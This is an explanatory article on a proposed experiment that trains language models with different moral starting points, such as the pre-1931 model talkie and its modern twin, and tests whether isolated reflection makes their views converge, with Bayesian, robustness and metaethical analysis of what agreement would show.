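# Training AI systems on different values to test whether moral reflection converges

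## What is the experiment, and where did the idea come from?

Moral convergence is the idea that people who begin with different values would come to agree if they all reflected carefully enough. It is hard to test on people because researchers can't raise children in different moral traditions and keep them apart while they reflect. A similar test is possible with language models, which are AI systems that produce text and pick up their apparent opinions from the text they learn from. In the proposed experiment, researchers would give several models different moral starting points, have each one examine and revise its moral views alone, and check whether the models' views end up closer together than they began.

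Suppose two language models are asked whether a wife must obey her husband. One learned only from text published before 1931 and the other from the present-day web, so the first would probably lean towards yes and the second towards no. Each model then looks for objections to its answer, hard cases, and conflicts with other things it accepts, and then answers again. This case is imaginary, but the models exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, which was trained only on pre-1931 text, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture that was trained on web text.

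If both models end at no, most of the difficulty is in working out why they agree. They may have reached the right answer through reflection. They may also agree because their makers built them the same way, or because the older texts already contained elements of the modern view (there were many feminists before 1931).

### The four steps

1. Create different starting points. The experimenter trains the models on different texts, or trains them to follow different written values. This is diversification, and each resulting model is a reflector.
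2. Check that the starting points differ. Before any reflection, the experimenter puts a large set of moral questions to each reflector and records the answers.
3. Let each reflector think in isolation. No reflector sees what another has written, and ideally no common judge steers them all.
4. Compare the end points, with the same questions as in step two.

Convergence can be measured by having each reflector rate its agreement with the same moral claims from 0 to 1. The distance between two reflectors is the average gap between their ratings across all the claims. With more than two reflectors, this distance is averaged over all pairs. Convergence is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end.

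Suppose the pre-1931 model starts at 0.8 on the claim that a wife must obey, and the modern one starts at 0.1. After reflection, they are at 0.3 and 0.1. The distance between them has fallen from 0.7 to 0.2, a convergence of 0.5. Convergence would also be 0.5 if the models ended at 0.55 and 0.35, even though the modern model would have moved a long way towards accepting the claim. So researchers also need to record which models moved and where they ended up.

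Step two is essential because if two models both start and end at 0.1, we learn nothing about reflection from their agreement. Some papers also use "convergence" to mean that a single model reports having no more revisions to make. We call that "stopping" here, because two models can both stop while one is at 0.8 and the other is at 0.1.

### How a model comes to have values at all

A model is trained in two main stages, and researchers can diversify the training at either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. Levine and colleagues pretrained talkie on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law. The result is a base model, which continues text in the style of its training data and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

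Post-training supplies the habit and much of what a user would call the model's character. The talkie team began with question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie towards the ones it rated higher. This creates a problem for step three, because a present-day model has influenced how the 1930 model replies.

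Another post-training tool is a constitution, a written statement of values. The researcher Carl Shulman explains the method in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The developer writes rules in ordinary language, for instance that the AI should choose the less offensive of two responses. A model then judges which response fits the rule better, in place of human graders, and the developer trains the AI on those judgments. A developer could train two copies of one base model on different constitutions, so that they start from different values.

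Another influence, which no one writes down, is the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Most people, for example, continue the sequence 2, 4, 6 with 8, although any number of formulas fit the first three terms and continue differently. Reflectors that share a learning method also share its inductive bias, whatever texts they read.

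### What it means for a machine to reflect

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines moral reflection as testing one's moral judgments against reasons, counterexamples and the demand for coherence. The definition is deliberately neutral on whether there are moral facts for the judgments to match. It is close to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. For example, a reflector might believe that a household needs a head and that the husband should fill that role, but also that a wife should refuse if her husband orders her to beat their child. These beliefs conflict, so the reflector has to revise the principle, the judgment, or the scope of one of them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a model that learned from people's moral judgments, points out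 that people can use Rawls's method whether or not they believe in objective ethics. But the method doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium. A clever enough reflector could add exceptions to the principle that the husband is the head, and reach an equilibrium that still includes it.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) calls not only for testing but also for AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. What counts as a change of priorities in a machine depends on which of three candidate procedures is used.

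The form of reflection that takes the least compute is reasoning in text. The model writes out the case for and against a view, then gives a final answer. This doesn't change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a fresh conversation begins with the old view. An experimenter can repeat the exercise hundreds of times and see how often the model reaches the same answer. But a model that rejects wifely obedience in one transcript and defends it in the next has hardly changed its mind in the way a person does.

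A model can also rewrite its own principles. It receives its constitution, or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), with permission to amend it. The amended text governs the next round. The revision lasts, and people can read it line by line. But the model keeps its dispositions from pretraining, which may conflict with the new wording.

Retraining changes the model more deeply than the other methods do. The experimenter collects the answers the model gave after reflection and trains the model on them, so that it gives those answers without reflecting first. Repeating this over many rounds is the closest a machine comes to growing into a new outlook. Retraining is also the most expensive method, and its results are the hardest to interpret because training on one set of answers can shift the model's views on topics those answers didn't cover.

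Models that agree under one of these procedures may not agree under the others. For example, two models might reach the same conclusion in a written transcript but diverge when retrained.

### Where the idea came from

No single person seems to have invented the experiment. Its parts appeared separately over several years, often in blog posts and talks, and usually for other purposes.

The idea comes partly from the thought that the number of end points moral reflection can reach bears on what morality is. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), a blog post, describes moral progress as restating one's values in better concepts, often supplied by science. It argues that a realist expects this process to have only a few possible outcomes, perhaps one, while an anti-realist expects many. The number of outcomes, which could in principle be counted, would then be evidence in the dispute between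 them. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an undated forum post, separates the two questions. It argues that a realist and an anti-realist could agree that human values will never converge, and the realist would still believe that one set of values is the true one. It recommends studying convergence as an ordinary empirical question and setting the realism debate aside.

The idea of using agreement among separate judges as a guide to the truth is much older than AI. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* compares it to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses tends to be more accurate than a single guess, and suggests that a moral realist could hope for the same from pooled moral judgments. In an 80,000 Hours interview from the GPT-4 era, Shulman applies the idea to AI. He imagines rival political parties each training an AI purely for predictive accuracy.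 He expects the AIs would give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree on when dinosaurs lived, and someone who couldn't check the reasoning could still treat the agreement as a sign that the answers are right. His example concerns facts, but he later argues that philosophy should use the rules of reasoning that have worked on checkable questions.

The idea of varying the models' training texts has a separate source. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk that treats the models of 2024 as current, Evans proposed training models only on text from before a chosen date. He also suggested training one model only on Western texts and another only on Chinese texts, from centuries when each civilisation knew little of the other's writing. He wanted to explore counterfactual intellectual history and did not discuss ethics, but these two models would be natural candidates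 for step one.

Others have connected AI and moral convergence directly. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that AI systems might find moral patterns that cultural and historical bias hides from people. *Convergence of human and AI values*, a forum post that predates the Forethought series, predicts that AIs should converge more on values as they get better at reasoning. If experiments found no such trend, its author writes, they would at least rule out one hypothesis about how to align AI. The prediction is about capability, though, and models could satisfy it merely because stronger models are trained in similar ways.

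The proposal closest to the full experiment appeared in the summer of 2026 in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a later piece in Bentham's Bulldog's Forethought series. He starts from the claim that it is easier to recognise that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. If that holds generally, human philosophers can grade AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are, and developers can use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after, and so on, in what he calls an escalating ladder. Graders at every stage are supposed to judge the quality of the reasoning and ignore whether they like the conclusion, unless it is so bad that the reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere.

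Convergence serves as a check on the ladder. Developers would train several different AIs as graders, see where the resulting models agree, and trust them only on those matters. The same post describes Shulman's plan to vary the AIs' epistemic constitutions, their written rules for weighing evidence and intuitions. It ends by suggesting that developers combine the methods and rely on the conclusions the methods share.

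Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that AIs able to get the important moral questions right are possible even in principle. He accepts that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case growing competence would lead to different moral views. He also accepts that, at some level, recognising good work may no longer be easier than producing it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this kind of recursive evaluation works well enough for the plan to succeed.

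Compared with the four steps, the ladder plan is incomplete at the start. It calls for different AIs but doesn't specify how they should differ, and it doesn't measure their moral views before the process begins. If the same committee of philosophers grades the first rung of every ladder, its preferences may influence every later rung. Reflection also works differently, because views change from one generation of models to the next rather than within a single model, and the end point is the last model's views.

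Agreement among AI philosophers might also be evidence about whether there are any moral truths. *Debate morality is objective*, a June 2025 forum post by the same author, defines moral realism as the claim that some moral truths are stance-independent, meaning that they do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. Suppose that AI philosophers built along quite different lines all concluded that eating animals is wrong. One would expect such agreement more often in a world with moral truths than in a world without them, so it ought to raise one's confidence in realism a little, though it would fall well short of proof. This conflicts with the claim, sometimes made by people who reject realism, that no observation could ever count in its favour. It would also be evidence if the systems disagreed about which moral theory is correct but all rejected the same one. Engineers could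 obtain this kind of evidence by building such systems, but the systems may share a bias, and the strength of the evidence depends on how far the builders can rule that out.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (September 2026) makes the more cautious claim that if some moral judgments are universally valid, an AI capable of open reflection could converge on them, at least until AI far surpasses people in moral capacity. The experiment would have to reason in the opposite direction, from observed agreement to moral truth, which is harder.

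### Has anyone run it?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have carried out all four steps of the experiment: giving AI systems deliberately different moral starting points, checking that those starting points differ, having each system reflect in isolation, and comparing where they end up. Existing studies each cover only some of these steps.

Models trained on text from different periods already exist for the first step. Besides talkie and its twin, *ProgressGym* (2024) provides 18 historical language models that draw on nine centuries of text, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The project had a related aim, which was to study the mechanisms behind moral progress so that AI systems could learn them.

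*Preliminary evidence for value convergence in AI models* is a small amateur test of the reflecting and comparing parts of the experiment. It ran 20 trials per model on one fictional case, in which the model manages a corporation's mining operations on a colony that is home to an intelligent alien species, the Veth. The models had to reason in several steps from first principles, without appealing to any established consensus. The test covers only the first and shallowest kind of reflection, and a single dilemma cannot show whether two sets of values have moved closer together overall.

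The *AI philosophy competition*, which Forethought funds, is a rough trial of the ladder's bottom rung. It accepts AI-produced essays until 31 October 2026, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. A committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge the essays, and results are due at the end of January. The results should give some idea of how good human experts think AI philosophy is, but the competition won't test whether the systems behind the essays agree.

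## What would agreement between differently trained AIs show?

Suppose someone ran all four steps, and the reflectors ended up much closer together than they began. Whether their agreement is evidence about morality depends on how likely they were to agree anyway. If almost any group of language models would have reached the same views, right or wrong, then their agreement is no evidence that those views are right.

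### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes this exact. Let T be the hypothesis that reflection tracks moral truth, which means that models that reflect tend to move towards true moral claims because those claims are true. Let A be the observation that the reflectors agree. Then:

P(T given A) = P(T) × P(A given T) ÷ [P(T) × P(A given T) + P(not T) × P(A given not T)]

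Suppose a researcher gives T a probability of 0.2 before the experiment. She thinks that if T is true, the reflectors will agree with probability 0.8 (not 1, because they may make mistakes or approach the truth slowly). If T is false, she thinks they could agree only by luck, with probability 0.05. If they agree, her probability for T rises to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.04), which is 0.8.

Now suppose the reflectors have something in common, such as having read many of the same books, that would make them agree with probability 0.6 even if T is false. The same agreement then raises her probability for T only from 0.2 to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.48), or 0.25. She has learned very little from an expensive experiment, even though it gave the result she hoped for.

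These figures are invented, but the comparison holds for real ones. The result depends almost entirely on P(A given not T), which nobody knows. Even if the researcher thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the shared cause exists, agreement brings her probability for T to about 0.66 instead of 0.8.

The probability of agreement by chance also depends on the questions. Two models that answer a yes-or-no question at random agree half the time, so a figure as low as 0.05 is plausible only for a very specific answer or a long list of questions. Even a long list provides less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because moral views are correlated. A model that gives up the view that a husband has authority over his wife will probably also give up the view that a father has the right to choose his daughter's husband.

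### Why else might the models agree?

The most obvious rival explanation for agreement is that all the models learned from human writing. Using writing from different centuries or cultures helps, but perhaps not much, because people everywhere share many basic values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists some of them, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to treat someone well who has treated us well. She thinks natural selection largely explains why these judgments are so common. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt they had reason to kill another male's young, and females might not have held it against them. So talkie and its modern twin, and models trained on Western or Chinese classics, would all start from the values of one species.

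Some norms are also useful to almost any agent, whatever it wants. An agent that cared only about collecting stamps would still need trading partners, so it would have a reason to keep its promises and return favours. Agents with nothing else in common could agree on such norms for this reason. Usefulness could easily explain why models agree on honesty between equals, but it would be a poor explanation if they agreed that people owe something to shrimp, which can't return favours.

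Designers' choices could also produce agreement. If several companies reward their models for sounding tolerant and moderate, the models may reason their way back to tolerance and moderation whatever values the experimenter gave them. The instruction to reflect can have the same effect. A prompt that asks each model to give everyone's interests equal weight already contains a main premise of the argument for utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever brings about the most well-being overall.

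Deep learning itself may also bias networks towards certain moral views. For example, if training tends to produce views that a few simple rules can summarise, networks could drift towards the same views even when their training texts and designers have nothing in common.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about human history. Over the centuries, more people have come to reject slavery and torture and to accept votes for women. Michael Smith, in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, and later Michael Huemer argued that the best explanation of such trends is that people were discovering moral truths. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, grants that the trend is real but replies that people also come to agree for reasons unrelated to good arguments. For example, a skilled speaker can win over an audience with a bad argument, or a group living under a foreign power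 can lose the means of keeping its own moral outlook alive.

Hassan also cites a 1936 experiment in which M. A. Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first, but converged when they had to describe it to a group. So people can converge even when there is nothing to find. Isolating the reflectors would remove this group pressure, but not the effects of their earlier training.

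The philosopher Bernard Williams went further. Hassan reports that Williams accepted that people might one day share an ethical outlook, but denied that the way things are would have guided them to it, as it can guide scientists. Someone with his view would initially give T a very low probability, and the experiment could do little to raise it. If she starts at 0.01, she reaches only 0.14 even in the favourable version of the example, where luck is the only rival explanation.

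### Why varied evidence counts for more

The experiment's proposed remedy is to vary how the AIs are trained. Claveau and Grenier state the underlying principle in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*: other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

Biologists who build mathematical models have relied on a similar idea for decades. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) faced the problem that every workable model of an animal population contains false simplifications. He proposed building several models with different simplifications and looking for the results they share, which he called "the intersection of independent lies," because those results probably don't depend on any one simplification.

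The philosopher William Wimsatt calculated that if five sources each have a 0.3 chance of misleading us, and they go wrong independently, the chance that all five mislead us is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If there is a 0.1 chance that one shared flaw misleads every source, the chance that they all mislead us is at least 0.1, however many sources there are.

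In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach doubts that scientists are seeking independence when they vary their methods. His main example is Robert Brown, a botanist who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the motion was peculiar to that plant, whose pollen was unusually large and cylindrical, so he tried other plants. The motion might still have come from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, and their particles moved too. Einstein's work on molecules explained the motion almost eighty years later.

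Brown's experiments were nearly identical and used much the same equipment, so a fault in one could easily have been a fault in all. They were convincing because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a new way of getting the same result supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts the result and some rival that hasn't yet been ruled out predicts that it won't appear. On this account, it doesn't matter how different the new method is in other respects.

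Adding one model whose training text was independent of the others' would be a better test than adding ten more models trained on the present-day web. It could help show whether agreement between the models reflects moral truth or a common source in their training text.

Schupbach also works out how much a hypothesis gains when a rival is ruled out. The gain is larger if the rival was more plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier evidence better. Suppose the researcher gives probability 0.2 to T, 0.4 to shared text and 0.4 to all other explanations. Agreement has probability 0.8 under T, 0.8 under shared text and 0.05 under the others. When the first reflectors agree, the probability of T rises to only 0.32, because shared text explains the agreement just as well. Then a reflector trained on unconnected text reaches the same view. If the shared-text explanation firmly predicted that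 it wouldn't, this result rules that explanation out, and the probability of T rises to about 0.89.

Agreement in a real experiment will seldom rule out every rival explanation. It is only weak evidence against an explanation that weakly predicts disagreement, and the researcher may not have thought of every explanation.

The general principle has exceptions too. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found cases in which less varied evidence is stronger, assuming that an unreliable source answers at random. Suppose a reflector has a one in ten chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one endorses a surprising claim at random one time in ten. If a single reflector endorses the claim in two separate runs, that result is about 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If two independent reflectors endorse it once each, the result is only about 4.5 times as likely.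 The repeated answer is stronger evidence because it suggests that the reflector isn't guessing.

That reasoning fails if the reflector has a fixed bias, because it will repeat the same mistake every time. Claveau (2013) showed that the variety principle holds again when unreliable sources are systematically biased rather than random. Language models' errors are probably more systematic than random, since they come from training. Running one reflector a thousand times may show that it has a settled view, but not that the view is right. Claveau also found that greater independence doesn't always strengthen confirmation, though this depends on how one measures independence, which philosophers dispute. Claveau and Grenier later concluded that the principle is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

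A further worry is that the reflectors may not observe anything. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreeing sources are theoretical models. Brown observed real specks in water, whereas several mathematical models of foxes and rabbits can agree about rabbits even if nobody has observed any. The reflectors may be more like these models. They reason from text, and unless reasoning can itself discover moral truths, their agreement shows only what follows from the material they were given.

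### What agreement means on different views of morality

Moral realists have the most to gain from the experiment, since they think there are moral truths to discover through reflection. Street challenges them to explain how the values that natural selection gave us relate to the independent truths they believe in.

If evolutionary pressure is unrelated to moral truth, then forming values under that pressure is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would arrive only by luck. Street doesn't think reflection can fix this, because we can only test moral judgments against other moral judgments, which came from the same source.

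The realist could instead say that selection favoured true judgments. That is a scientific claim, and Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for their children, whether or not the thought was true.

Training puts AI models in a similar position. A model makes a moral judgment because judgments like it helped the model predict text or earned high ratings, and a judgment can do either without being true.

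But the experiment could also produce evidence against Street's view. If reflection only sorts through the values a mind starts with, AIs with very different starting values should continue to disagree. If they came to agree, and researchers had ruled out other causes, then something besides their starting values would probably be guiding their reflection. That would be hard to explain on her account. In practice, it is difficult to give AIs starting values that differ enough, because all their training text comes from humans.

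Realists have also answered her directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, picks one normative claim and argues that realists can escape the dilemma either way, because one side of it is harmless to them if the claim is true and the other is harmless if it is false. A reader who finds either reply convincing can assign T a higher probability before the experiment.

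For a constructivist, a procedure of reasoning fixes what is morally true, so there is no further fact that the procedure could miss. Street describes one such view, in which a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so in reflective equilibrium. Street counts this view as anti-realist because it makes the truth depend on the person's attitudes. An AI that had reached equilibrium would then be right about its own reasons by definition, without a second AI to confirm it. Agreement between AIs would instead show how far the verdict depends on where one starts. If a model trained on the newspapers of the 1920s and one trained on today's web both ended up rejecting the idea that wives should obey their husbands, people with values somewhere between the two might well reject it after reflection too.

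A constructivist would also see the rival explanations differently. Training the AIs on shared human text is a flaw in a test for moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, but an advantage for finding out what human beings would conclude. A designer who rewards one particular answer spoils the experiment for both purposes, because the AI never gets to follow the reflection procedure.

Michael Smith's early theory made agreement part of what it is for something to be good. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains that he wanted values to be objective without adding anything to the world beyond natural facts. But two people can both be well informed and have perfectly coherent desires, and still want different things. So he added the requirement that something is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism would converge on desiring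 it.

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argued that Smith had justified neither the requirement nor his confidence that rational people would meet it. The requirement is also very easy to break, because a single rational person who disagrees is enough. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith never adequately answered Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who seems to reason well but doesn't care about his victims.

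On Smith's early theory, ten models that agreed after reflection would be a tiny sample of all possible rational agents, and a single well-informed, coherent holdout would count heavily against the claim that all such agents would converge. Smith no longer thinks this approach can succeed. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he instead derives two moral principles from what it is to be an agent. One resembles a deontological principle, which forbids some acts even when they would have good results, and the other resembles a principle that judges acts by their results. If the derivation works, the models' agreement would be at most a check for errors in it.

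Anti-realists who aren't constructivists can accept any result without drawing a moral conclusion from it, but they may still find it useful. A company writing a constitution for a model with millions of users might prefer values that reflectors from many traditions came to accept, since fewer users would object to them. And if reflection kept leading to the same end point, and the other explanations for this had failed, those who had expected many end points would have a reason to reconsider.

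### Two objections

Some people online have objected that whoever designs a mind can make it believe anything. A developer could, for example, train ten models to conclude that eating meat is fine, and their agreement would show only what the developer wanted.

The natural reply is that a researcher can set the starting points and leave the end points alone. That is harder than it sounds. If she builds improved versions of existing human minds, they inherit human intuitions. If she tries to keep people out by letting artificial minds evolve over millions of generations, the survivors may come to believe that they ought to have as many descendants as possible, because minds with that belief outbreed the rest. That wouldn't make the belief true. (Evolution hasn't produced this belief in most humans, so the outcome isn't certain either.)

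The objection shows that the researcher should assume a high chance of agreement without tracking until she has evidence that her reflectors could easily have reached other conclusions, though it doesn't prove that every design settles the answer in advance. It also means that no one can show that all possible minds would agree, because someone could always build one that didn't. This is a serious problem for Smith's early theory but not for the Bayesian argument, which needs only a difference in probabilities.

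Another objection is that the models' agreement would add no evidence beyond the arguments they found. If an AI philosopher discovers why eating animals is wrong, it should be able to tell us, and then we can judge the argument ourselves.

The reply is that people reasonably rely on experts whose arguments they haven't checked. Someone who knows nothing about vaccines can become more confident in them after learning that most scientists think they work. But scientists have a track record on questions whose answers we could later check, and AI philosophers have no such record in ethics.

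The objection is only partly right. When an argument is short and clear, anyone who has followed it gains little from hearing that five models accept it too. But a reader of a three-hundred-page argument can't be sure she hasn't missed a mistake. The judgments of several separately trained models give her some protection against that, and against arguments that are persuasive but unsound. However, agreement is most useful when people can't follow the reasoning, which is also when they are least able to tell whether the models share an error.

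Researchers should keep the models' arguments as well as their verdicts. Two models that condemn meat-eating with the same three examples from a famous book probably got the view from the book. If one argued from religious duties of mercy and the other from the science of pain, a common source would be less likely.

### What if the models don't agree?

Disagreement would be ambiguous too. In the example, it would lower the researcher's probability for T from 0.2 to 0.05 with only luck as a rival, and to about 0.11 with the shared cause. In the second case, agreement would raise the probability only to 0.25. She would learn more from disagreement there because the models were likely to agree whether or not T was true.

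But models can also fail to agree for reasons that have little to do with moral truth. They may reason badly, stop too early, or stick to their first views because someone trained them to. They may also differ about the facts. Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental only if it would last among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts. The pre-1931 model's training data contains nothing about the women who have led governments and companies since then, so if the model keeps defending the husband's authority, its disagreement with its twin may not be fundamental.

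Even a fundamental disagreement may count little against moral realism. Most realists could accept a permanent disagreement over whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity, an example Hassan mentions. A permanent disagreement over slavery would count much more against realism, though some philosophers think even lasting disagreement would not show that realism is false.

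## Is there reason to expect reflection to bring different starting points together?

Some philosophers expect careful reflection to bring different moral views together, and others expect it to drive them apart. Neither side has settled the matter by argument. A few researchers have built small computer models of reflection, which at least show what would have to be true for each side to be right.

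### The argument from human reflection

According to the convergent morality thesis, a sizeable share of possible minds, including ours, would end up wanting roughly the same things if they reflected long and well enough. The thesis predicts what minds would come to want, so people can accept it without believing in moral truths.

One defender puts the probability of the convergence thesis at about 75% but admits the figure is shaky. The argument starts from how people already treat moral thinking. When we reflect, we tend to reach conclusions through arguments our earlier selves would have found persuasive. We also tend to move towards the views of clever people who have thought hard about a question, rather than expecting them to move towards ours. And if we had to give someone control of the universe, we might care less about their present moral views than about whether they would try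 hard to find out what is right.

These attitudes would make little sense if everyone's values were arbitrary. They are stronger in ethics than in matters of taste, though less secure than in mathematics. But they are also stronger towards people from cultures like our own, which critics say could be mere conformity. We might feel no pull towards the conclusions of a society we had never dealt with.

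The defender doubts that human morality is only a set of rules that almost any agent would find useful, such as a ban on theft. Much of it probably developed because it helped people raise more children, but people who reflect on their values seldom conclude that having more children is the point of them. That leaves three possible outcomes, with rough probabilities:

- Each person ends up with noticeably different values, and the agreement we see now is temporary (40%).
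- Many people end up agreeing, but for reasons peculiar to human beings (15%).
- Many people end up agreeing with one another and with some alien minds, perhaps those that also evolved in social groups (45%).

The rest of the 75% presumably comes from minds that still value different things but adopt a common aim as a kind of bargain. Agreement among humans alone gets only 15% because it requires human minds to be unusually close to one another compared with their distance from all other minds. That figure seems too low, since humans share a long evolutionary history and a helpless childhood and could easily share values that no alien would have.

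An experiment with language models could count against lasting disagreement, the 40% outcome, but it could hardly help us choose between purely human agreement and something wider, because all the models learn from human writing. If agreement between the models ruled out lasting disagreement, the probability of purely human agreement would rise from 15% to 25% and that of something wider from 45% to 75%, so the ratio between them would still be three to one.

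### Why longer reflection might drive people apart

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against expecting convergence. It asks whether most people with power would, under good conditions, come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. The essay accepts that people with very different outlooks already agree about a lot, but its explanations for that agreement give little reason to expect more.

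Much of what people agree on is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. But they will want different things once technology lets them pursue their aims to the limit. The first might want to fill the world with undifferentiated bliss, in which nobody has any significant preferences, and the second would see little value in that.

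People also conform because it is to their advantage. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The texts that reflectors learn from contain the results of many such episodes.

Another explanation is that people have hardly begun to reflect, so their views have not had time to move far apart. Forethought pictures moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. If two people start at the same place and each take one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 140 metres apart after 10,000.

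The AI systems in the experiment start far apart, and if their views changed at random on an unbounded scale, they would on average move further apart. A rating scale from 0 to 1 can hide this, because ratings can't go past the ends. Two ratings that move at random between 0 and 1 for long enough will be about a third apart on average. Systems that started 0.7 apart would then appear to have converged by about 0.37, although nothing had drawn them together.

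Forethought also doubts that the moral progress of recent centuries will continue by itself. Liberal values may have spread because industrial economies favoured them, in which case they could lose ground once economies no longer need human labour. Some groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading, which chickens can't do. A model reflecting in isolation would have nobody protesting to it. If it were trained on pre-1931 text, it would have to reach by argument alone the conclusions about women's rights that later women's movements spread partly by forcing people to pay attention.

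The essay's main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, people who reflect are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the truth may be so strange and demanding that they don't act on it. People may prefer not to learn the truth if moral beliefs motivate us by themselves, or may learn it and carry on as before if they don't. This is a serious worry about the future, but it matters less for the experiment, which compares the models' stated views.

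Suppose instead that there are no objective moral truths, and that what is right for each person depends on what an idealised version of her would want. The result of reflection then depends on what Forethought calls free parameters, which are choices that nothing outside her own preferences can settle. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. People who reject objective moral truths because they find them mysterious have the same reason to reject the idea of a single, objectively correct way to reflect.

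This is a strong argument against exact agreement. Forethought thinks agreement must be exact or nearly exact, because a future that only roughly matched the right values would lose most of its possible value. The argument is weaker against convergence as the experiment measures it, because reflectors that started 0.7 apart could come within 0.2 of each other even if a free parameter then kept them there forever.

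The random walk is also a simplification, because a person who finds a contradiction in her views can remove it in a limited number of ways, and some may be much more attractive than others. Whether this brings people's views closer together depends on how they reflect.

### One mind reflecting, step by step

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) turns reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can run. The procedure starts with a fixed list of sentences and fixed rules about which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and she may have no view on some of the others. Her principles form her theory, which is a consistent set of sentences from the same list. She first chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given her theory, and repeats both steps until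 neither the theory nor the commitments change.

The score has three parts:

- Account measures how well the theory's consequences match her commitments.
- Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences.
- Faithfulness measures how far she has kept her original commitments.

In their examples, account has a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

Their main example has seven abstract sentences. The version below keeps its logical structure but replaces the sentences with claims about promises. It also adds a second person, Ben, whose starting point mirrors Anna's. A dash means that the person has no view on the claim.

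| Claim | Anna, start | Anna, end | Ben, start | Ben, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Breaking a promise is always wrong. | – | yes | – | no |
| 2. Doing less good than one could is always wrong. | – | no | – | yes |
| 3. It is wrong to break a promise to a dead friend, even if this affects nobody. | yes | yes | – | – |
| 4. It is wrong to break a promise to pay a rich friend in order to feed the poor. | yes | yes | – | no |
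| 5. It is wrong to break a promise to feed a neighbour's hungry child. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. One should miss a promised lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital. | – | no | yes | yes |
| 7. It is wrong to walk past a drowning stranger. | – | – | yes | yes |

Anna could make each of her three judgments a principle. To score this theory's account, she adds one penalty point for every commitment it contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every consequence of the theory she hasn't yet accepted. She divides the total by seven, squares the quotient and subtracts the result from 1. Her only penalty is 0.3, because claim 4 implies that claim 2 is false and she has no view on claim 2 yet, so account is 0.998.

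To score systematicity, she subtracts 1 from the number of principles, divides by the number of consequences (which include the principles themselves), squares the result, and subtracts that from 1. With three principles and four consequences, the score is 0.75. She has given up nothing, so faithfulness is 1, and the total is 0.35 × 0.998 + 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.86.

Claim 1 alone scores higher. It implies all three of her judgments, and a theory with a single principle always gets 1 for systematicity, so the total is about 0.99. She adopts it, then accepts its other consequences, including that claims 2 and 6 are false. Her score is now 1, which no change can improve, so she stops. Ben adopts claim 2 by the same steps.

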